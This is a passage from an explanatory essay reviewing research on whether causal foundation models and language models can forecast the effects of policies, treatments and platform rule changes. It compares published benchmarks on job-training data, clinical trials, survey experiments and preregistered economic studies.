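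Theory helped much less when it was only approximately right. When Xu replaced the true equations of the textbook economy with a linear approximation, the resulting model had about twice the error of an ordinary neural network under large shocks.

Xu's experiments and those of Gupta and Imas use the same equations to generate the training data and the test data, so the theory is true by construction. A network that passes such a test has learned the economist's model from data the model generated. If real people behave differently from the model, the network repeats the model's errors.

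In the rebate example, suppose an economist believes that people look ahead and trains a network on simulated economies with many different carry-overs. If people actually spend out of habit, the network's forecast for a new carry-over will be wrong. Records from the old regime would not have revealed the error in advance, because they fit both theories. Xu acknowledges this danger and notes that synthetic data matter most where researchers cannot check them against real data.

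Adding real data to the training set can correct a theory where the data and the theory overlap. *Learning the Macroeconomic Language* (2025) describes a transformer trained on actual economic statistics and millions of artificial data sets from a DSGE model. The paper tests how well the transformer forecasts the economy up to 2025, but not how well it predicts the effects of a policy.

### Networks trained on many causal systems

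A network trained on one economic theory inherits that theory. Causal foundation models avoid committing to a single theory by training on a huge variety of invented causal systems. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, describe the procedure that these models share:

1. Draw a structural causal model at random from a prior, which is a distribution over possible causal systems that the developer has chosen.
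2. Simulate passive records from it.
3. Intervene on the treatment in the same system and simulate the outcomes.
4. Train a network to predict those outcomes from the passive records.
5. Repeat with new systems, often millions of times.

After this training, the network's weights stay fixed. Given a new data set, the network estimates the effect of a treatment within seconds or minutes. The analyst doesn't have to choose an estimator or fit any models.

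Such a network has learned which causal systems were common in its training, not how to infer causes from correlations, which the causal hierarchy theorem rules out. Suppose the prior contains only the two coin worlds, and the user supplies unlimited records of X and Y. The records cannot distinguish the worlds, so the network can at best average over them.

| Share of training systems that were World A | Prediction for P(Y=1 \| do(X=1)) |
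|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Half | 0.70 |
| Nine in ten | 0.86 |
| All | 0.90 |

Every row uses the same records, so the differences come entirely from the developer's choice of prior. The structural assumptions have moved from the analyst's causal diagram into the program that generates the training data, where they are harder to see.

In *Do-PFN*, Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025) chose a broad prior that includes systems with hidden confounders. Their network is small, with 7.3 million parameters, and took 48 hours to train on a single graphics card. They tested it on 100 simulated data sets from each of six kinds of causal system. Do-PFN did about as well as methods that had the correct causal diagram, and better than standard methods without it. A network with the same prior, but trained to predict passive records instead of interventions, was much less accurate, so training on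 interventions clearly helped.

Robertson and colleagues prove that training Do-PFN finds the approximation to the effects of interventions that is best on average over the systems in the prior. They stress that this does not mean it can estimate every effect. Where a hidden confounder leaves the effect undetermined, the network should predict a wide range of outcomes, and in their tests the range was about the right width. For a yes-or-no outcome, however, the prediction is a single probability, so 0.70 could mean either that Y follows in 70 percent of cases or that the network cannot distinguish a world where Y follows in 90 percent of cases from one where it follows in 50 percent.

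Ma, Frauen and colleagues (2025) object to a prior of this kind in *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks*. They prove that if the prior includes systems in which the records do not determine the effect, the estimate generally does not converge to the right answer, even with unlimited data. In the coin table, for example, a network trained on both worlds never reaches 0.90 if the user is in World A.

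In their own system, CausalFM, the user states the causal setting, and each setting has a separate network. The user can specify that the data include all confounders, that an instrument is available, or that the treatment works only through a recorded intermediate variable (the front-door setting). The network for that setting then does the estimation. This is the same division of labour as in double machine learning.

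In tests by Ma and colleagues, CausalFM's average error in estimating individual effects was lower than Do-PFN's in every setting. The difference was small when the data included all confounders (0.52 against 0.59 on simulated data) and larger in the front-door setting (0.85 against 1.27). Specifying the setting helps most when the effect has to be calculated from the data in an unusual way. But a user who specifies the wrong setting gets a misleading answer, as with any other method.

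### A test on job training

Stith and colleagues compared these models on data based on the American job-training study that Robert LaLonde used in 1986. The participants' characteristics are real, but the outcomes are simulated, so the true effects are known. The simulated outcomes depend only on recorded characteristics, so there is no hidden confounding. The comparison also includes Vahid Balazadeh and colleagues' CausalPFN, whose prior contains only systems without hidden confounders. The table gives the average error in the estimated average effect, as a percentage of the true effect, for two versions of the data.

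| Method | 16,177 people | 2,675 people |
|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 17% | 24% |
| Do-PFN | 88% | 89% |
| CausalFM | 94% | 95% |
| Separate outcome models for treated and untreated people | 28% | 4% |
| Reweighting by the probability of treatment | 15% | 8% |

CausalPFN did about as well as the better conventional methods and took 18 seconds, while the separate outcome models took half an hour. Do-PFN and CausalFM estimated effects close to zero, so they missed most of the benefit of the training.

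CausalFM failed even though Stith and colleagues used the correct version, the one for data without hidden confounders. A correct causal assumption was therefore not enough. The prior also determines how large the effects are and how strong the confounding is in the training systems, and a network can go wrong if the user's data are unlike those systems. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, which included a different simulation based on the same study, CausalFM had done slightly better than CausalPFN, so the ranking of these models depends heavily on the test.

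Stith and colleagues also review work by Melnychuk and others, who found that some causal foundation models give biased estimates of average effects because of their priors. They suggest that the invented systems contained too little confounding. The problem resembles the regularisation bias that double machine learning removes, and they propose a similar correction.

Newer models make some of the hidden assumptions visible again. Some let the user enter partial causal knowledge, such as which of two variables comes first in the causal order, and this knowledge improves the estimates considerably. Others return a range of possible effects when the data do not determine a single one. But according to Stith and colleagues, nobody has published a study of what makes a good prior for these models.

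Instead of inventing a prior, a developer could try training the network on real experiments so that it learns which causal systems are common. Stith and colleagues consider this impractical at present. Training requires reliable outcomes for every combination of person and treatment, but a real experiment provides each person's outcome under only one treatment. Researchers can compare similar people who received different treatments, but the more precisely they define "similar", the fewer matches they find.

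## How well do language models predict the effects of policies?

The text used to train language models includes reports of thousands of real experiments, as well as economic theory, accounts of past reforms and everyday claims about what causes what. For this reason, as Pearl acknowledged, the limits of passive data don't apply to them in the same way as to a network trained on the hotel's bookings. Their forecasts can still be wrong, so researchers have to test them.

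A language model could forecast a policy's effects in several ways. Suppose a government asks what would happen if it paid parents to send their children to school. The model might recall the results of the Mexican programme, or it might reason that a payment makes school more attractive relative to work. Or the government might have it play the part of a thousand parents, with and without the payment, and count how many choose school in each case.

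Recall is useful only if the new country resembles the old one. Reasoning works if the mechanism described is the one that matters, and simulation works if the simulated parents respond to money as real parents do. These are structural assumptions, even if no analyst has written them down.

### Forty published policy evaluations

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four models on 40 policy evaluations from economics and social science, chosen partly because they were prominent enough to be in the training data. In 26 cases the model had to choose between an increase, a decrease and no significant change, and in the other 14 it had to answer yes or no. Across 8,000 trials, the models were right 79.6 percent of the time. They scored 98.7 percent on the yes-or-no questions but 69.3 percent on the three-way ones, where guessing would score 33 percent.

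Overall accuracy was 96.3 percent for GPT-5.2, 79.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 74.7 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 67.6 for GPT-4.1. All four models now have successors. The paper emphasises failures on findings that contradict common sense, but on the three-way questions the models got 69 percent of the counter-intuitive cases right and 68.2 percent of the obvious ones. Reasoning step by step improved accuracy by 26.7 points on obvious cases and 13.8 on counter-intuitive ones.

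The two hardest cases were counter-intuitive. Only 39 percent of answers were right about an experiment in which day-care centres began fining parents for collecting their children late, and more parents came late. The usual explanation is that the fine turned a moral obligation into a service with a price. As with the welfare stigma that Rust describes, the policy changed a preference that a simple model would hold fixed.

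Accuracy also depended on how the question was worded. On the three-way questions, it fell from 72 percent with a plain question to 34.2 percent when the prompt included a claim that analysts agreed the policy had no effect. An official who includes a mistaken belief in the prompt could easily get an answer that confirms it.

He found no relationship between accuracy and how often other researchers had cited a study, and inferred that the models were not simply recalling well-known results. But every study in the set was well known, so this comparison was unlikely to detect recall. The models in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) may also have recalled results, since its 276 experiments came from the economics literature. *The AI interviewer*, a later paper on language models as interviewers, reports that the accuracy in that study was about 78 percent.

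Prior exposure to the events in a test can inflate a model's score considerably. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) tested models on 208 questions about events. Every model with enough questions from before its training cut-off scored 5 to 26 percentage points higher on those than on later ones. On the 94 uncontaminated questions alone, Claude Opus fell from second place to ninth.

### Simulated respondents

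*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported an early favourable result. It covered 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants. GPT-4 answered as many different Americans might after seeing each message, and the differences in its average answers between messages served as the predicted effects. These had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, which equalled or surpassed human forecasters. The correlation stayed high for studies that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended, so recall cannot be the whole explanation.

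Correlation does not measure errors of scale. If three messages raise support for a law by 1, 2 and 3 points, forecasts of 2, 4 and 6 have a perfect correlation with the truth. Steve Bickley, an economist writing about the version that *Nature* published in 2026, notes that the effects GPT-4 predicted were about twice the real size. Such forecasts can help a health department choose between two leaflets, but because they overstate the effects, they would mislead it about whether either is worth printing.

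*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) reports a much less favourable result. Li and Ji used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, all small and now old models, to simulate 59,508 participants in a climate experiment that had tested 11 interventions in 62 countries. They compared the models with two supervised regressions, which learn from real answers. The table gives average errors on a 100-point scale.

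| | Language models | Regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Error in a person's answer | 24.3–26.1 | 23.0–23.7 |
| Error in the effect of an intervention | 8.7–9.4 | 4.3–4.4 |

The language models' simulated answers were almost as realistic as the regressions' predictions, yet their estimates of the treatment effects were about twice as far off as the regressions' estimates. The experiment was already complete, so some of the training data could have included its results, but that would have helped the language models.

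A language model can give realistic answers but still predict effects inaccurately. Suppose that real support for a policy averages 60 without a message and 62 with it.

| Simulator | Without message | With message | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 60 | 62 | +2 |
| A | 61 | 60 | −1 |
| B | 70 | 72 | +2 |

Simulator A's averages are much closer to the real ones, but it gets the direction of the effect wrong. Simulator B's averages are all 10 points too high, so the error cancels out when one is subtracted from the other to calculate the effect.

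Choosing a method for its realism can therefore make the estimated effects less accurate. When Li and Ji gave the models examples of answers from similar people, the simulated answers became more realistic for all three models, but the error in the estimated effect rose in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of environmental action, it rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Asking the models to reason through a psychological theory reduced the error in eight of the nine combinations, although it didn't consistently make the answers more realistic. An analyst who could compare the simulated answers only with those of untreated people would have picked the worse method.

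Differences between the studies help explain the contrast with Hewitt and colleagues. Their experiments measured what Americans said in a survey, and their headline figure is higher when the predicted effects are in the right order. Li and Ji measured the size of the errors, across 62 countries, and included action as well as opinion. Errors were largest for action. Belief in climate change correlated with action at 0.11 among real participants, compared with 0.39 among those simulated by GPT-4o-mini and 0.75 when the model reasoned through the theory. The simulated people acted on their beliefs far more consistently than real people do, which is a serious fault if the policy is meant to change behaviour.

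Other work finds related faults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, reports that synthetic respondents exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) describes a study in which "digital twins" did not reproduce the views of the individuals they were modelled on. Further training can make simulated answers more realistic. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments, and the best one matched the distribution of answers in unseen studies 36 percent better. Li and Ji's results are a reason to check separately whether such models predict effects well.

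Simulated customers have been no better at predicting the results of commercial experiments. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026) examined 67 marketing tests in which a large online retailer randomly showed customers different versions of a page. For each test, an off-the-shelf language model simulated 1,000 of the actual customers from profiles of their past behaviour. The model is unlikely to have seen the results, because the tests were the retailer's own.

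The simulation got the direction of the effect right in 70 percent of the tests. Always predicting an improvement would have been right in 57 percent, and Hut and Masoero estimate that rerunning a test would reproduce its direction only 69 percent of the time. The simulation also tended to predict improvements, so they don't regard its score as clear evidence of skill.

The predicted effects were several times too large. Correcting the simulated click rates against customers' real behaviour before the test cut the squared error by a factor of about 77 in the 16 tests where this was tried. But most real effects were small, so any method that shrank the forecasts towards zero would also have removed much of the error.

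Inside a simulation there is no confounding, as there can be in observational data, because the researcher can run the same simulated customers with and without the change. *From Plausible to Causal* (Goyal, Chandrasekharan and colleagues, 2026) calls the results "simulator-conditional causal estimates". They are effects on simulated people, and researchers still have to show that real people respond in the same way.

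An explicit causal model may help a language model use such simulations. The Living Library's summary of *Automated Social Science* (2024) describes a system that simulated social situations and fitted a structural causal model to each. When asked directly about the simulation results, the language model predicted the signs of the effects well but not their sizes. Its predictions improved greatly once it had the fitted causal model. The test involved only simulated people, but it suggests that a language model can contain useful causal knowledge that direct questions don't bring out.

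### Does the forecast depend on the treatment?

A model can predict the result of a trial fairly well without knowing anything about the treatment. Effects are usually larger for some diseases and some ways of measuring recovery than for others. Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, separates this background knowledge from knowledge of the treatment by making each prediction twice, once with the drug described and once with it hidden:

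interventional skill = 1 − (squared error with the drug shown / squared error with the drug hidden)

The score is zero if hiding the drug makes no difference. Koyun took the trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, an American public registry, and tested four models on 878 comparisons whose results appeared in 2023 or later. One of the models was boosted trees, a conventional flexible model, trained on the registry's earlier trials. The middle columns show how much each model reduces squared error compared with predicting the same average effect for every drug.

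| Model | Drug hidden | Drug shown | Interventional skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 30% | 21% | −0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46% | 57% | 0.20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 35% | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36% | 40% | 0.08 |

The boosted trees seem competent by the usual standard, but information about the drug made their predictions worse. They could learn what a drug does only from other trials in the registry, whereas Sonnet 5's training text presumably covered pharmacology as well. When Koyun swapped the descriptions of the drug and its comparator, Sonnet 5's predicted effect changed sign in 86 percent of cases, as a causal forecast should.

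The score may understate how much the language models have learned about drugs, because the rest of a trial's description often reveals the treatment. When the drug was hidden, a language model could still identify its class 45 percent of the time.

It may also overstate their ability to forecast, since some results were probably in the training data. Koyun could exclude this only for Llama, an older model with a training cut-off of December 2023. On 217 comparisons from trials completed after that date, Llama's interventional skill was 0.01 (95 percent confidence interval −0.10 to 0.12). That range includes both zero and Llama's overall score of 0.08, so the test doesn't show whether the overall score reflects memory or understanding.

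### Forecasts of results the models had not seen

The best evidence on economic policy so far comes from Vivalt (2026), *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, published in November. Economists often register the plan of an experiment before they run it. Vivalt gave models these plans, without internet access, and asked them to forecast the effects. Vivalt then compared the forecasts with results from papers that first became public in 2026, after each model's training cut-off. Nearly all the experiments were randomised.

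For GPT-6 Astra, whose cut-off is 30 April 2026, this left 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome. If the outcome were monthly income with a standard deviation of $500, the error would be about $27. Forecasting each paper's effects from the average in the other papers gave a median error of 0.082. The table compares mean squared errors on these papers. The last column subtracts the part due to sampling error in the experiments, which Vivalt could do for 538 of the questions.

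| Forecast | Mean squared error | Without sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.023 | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.023 | 0.015 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.024 | 0.016 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| Average of the other papers | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| No effect | 0.040 | 0.038 |

Astra's squared error was 39 percent lower than that of the average of the other papers, or 55 percent lower with sampling error removed. The models differed little from one another, except for GPT-5.1.

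The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also fairly accurate. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the result 80 percent of the time. The ranges contained the result between 75 and 83 percent of the time for every model except GPT-5.1, for which the figure was 65 percent. Forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors, so an official could use the width to tell which forecasts to trust less.

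Leaked results probably don't explain the models' accuracy. Vivalt searched for earlier disclosures in talks, abstracts and news reports, and prompted the models to report any results they had memorized. They reported none for the papers in the sample, but some for papers already excluded. The models' forecasts still beat the average of the other papers' results after Vivalt removed up to half the papers, starting with those the models had forecast best.

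The selection of questions is a larger concern. Vivalt's procedure produced 14,103 questions from the plans, but only 1,459 had a matching result that passed every check. These came from well-documented studies, which may be easier to forecast. The models also tended to do better when the plan was longer. A plan can contain hints, such as results from a pilot, although leaving out papers with pilot findings changed little.

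Vivalt compared the models with simple rules, so the study doesn't show whether the models would beat an economist or a structural model given the same plan. Because most of the experiments offered a treatment to a limited group of people, the results are weaker evidence of how well the models would predict the effects of a national reform that changes wages, prices or everyone's expectations.

### When a platform changes its rules

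*No Note Is an Island* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests predictions about the effects of rules that apply to everyone. Users of Weibo, a Chinese social network, can attach corrections to misleading posts. Between November 2023 and October 2025, the platform changed the rules for these corrections five times, for instance by paying 5 to 50 yuan for some approved corrections. Fan and colleagues asked whether each rule change would be followed by an increase, a decrease or little change in four measures of activity, over the first two weeks and over days 29 to 90, for a total of 40 questions.

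| Forecaster | First two weeks | Days 29–90 | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 70.0% | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.3% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 56.7% | 46.7% | 51.7% |
| 12 people, on average | 51.2% | 48.7% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.6 | 53.3% | 25.0% | 39.2% |

Astra's lead over the human forecasters is large, but it comes from only five rule changes, and answers about the same change are likely to be right or wrong together. All five changes happened before Astra's training cut-off, so its training text could have included discussion of what followed. The daily figures are less likely to have been in that text, since Fan and colleagues compiled them from an archive of posts.

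Fan and colleagues obtained the correct answers by comparing actual activity with a projection of the earlier trend. These answers aren't causal effects either, because they include the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. The researchers also had the language models set the parameters of a simulation of the platform. Its forecasts of daily activity hardly followed the actual changes, with average correlations between −0.10 and 0.16.

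### Forecasting events and forecasting effects

AI systems have a stronger record at forecasting events. In September 2026 they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). Vivalt also cites a finding from July that models had probably matched the best human forecasters on another set of questions.

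Someone who is good at forecasting events isn't necessarily good at choosing policies. A forecaster who expects the hotel to be fuller on high-price nights will have a good record, but would be wrong to conclude that raising the price fills rooms.

Contests can't detect this mistake because they score the forecast only against what happened, whereas an experiment also has a control group that shows what would have happened without the policy. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (Yang, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to predict the returns on loans at interest rates that the lender had not charged. There were no outcomes at those rates, so Yang could test the model only at the rates borrowers had paid.

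### What would a decisive test look like?

Vivalt's method could become a decisive test with some changes. Vivalt collected the forecasts after the results were out and relied on cut-off dates and searches to rule out leaks of those results. It would be safer to publish the forecasts before the experiment begins, as Pathak and Shi did for the Boston school reform.

The policies would also have to lack close precedents in the literature. A trial of another school subsidy tests whether a model can adapt known results, not whether it can forecast the effects of an untried policy. Researchers would have to judge whether each policy is new enough before seeing the forecasts.

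For a policy that works through expectations, they would have to randomise the rule itself, as the hotel would to learn the effect of nightly price cuts. Such trials are expensive and slow, and they are impossible for a national interest-rate rule.

Researchers should record final forecasts at the same time from economists, a structural model, a flexible model trained on the local records, and the same language model with the policy hidden, as in Koyun's test. They would then score the predicted change in the outcome instead of its level. The machine-learning comparison on the Mexican subsidy did not score the predicted change.
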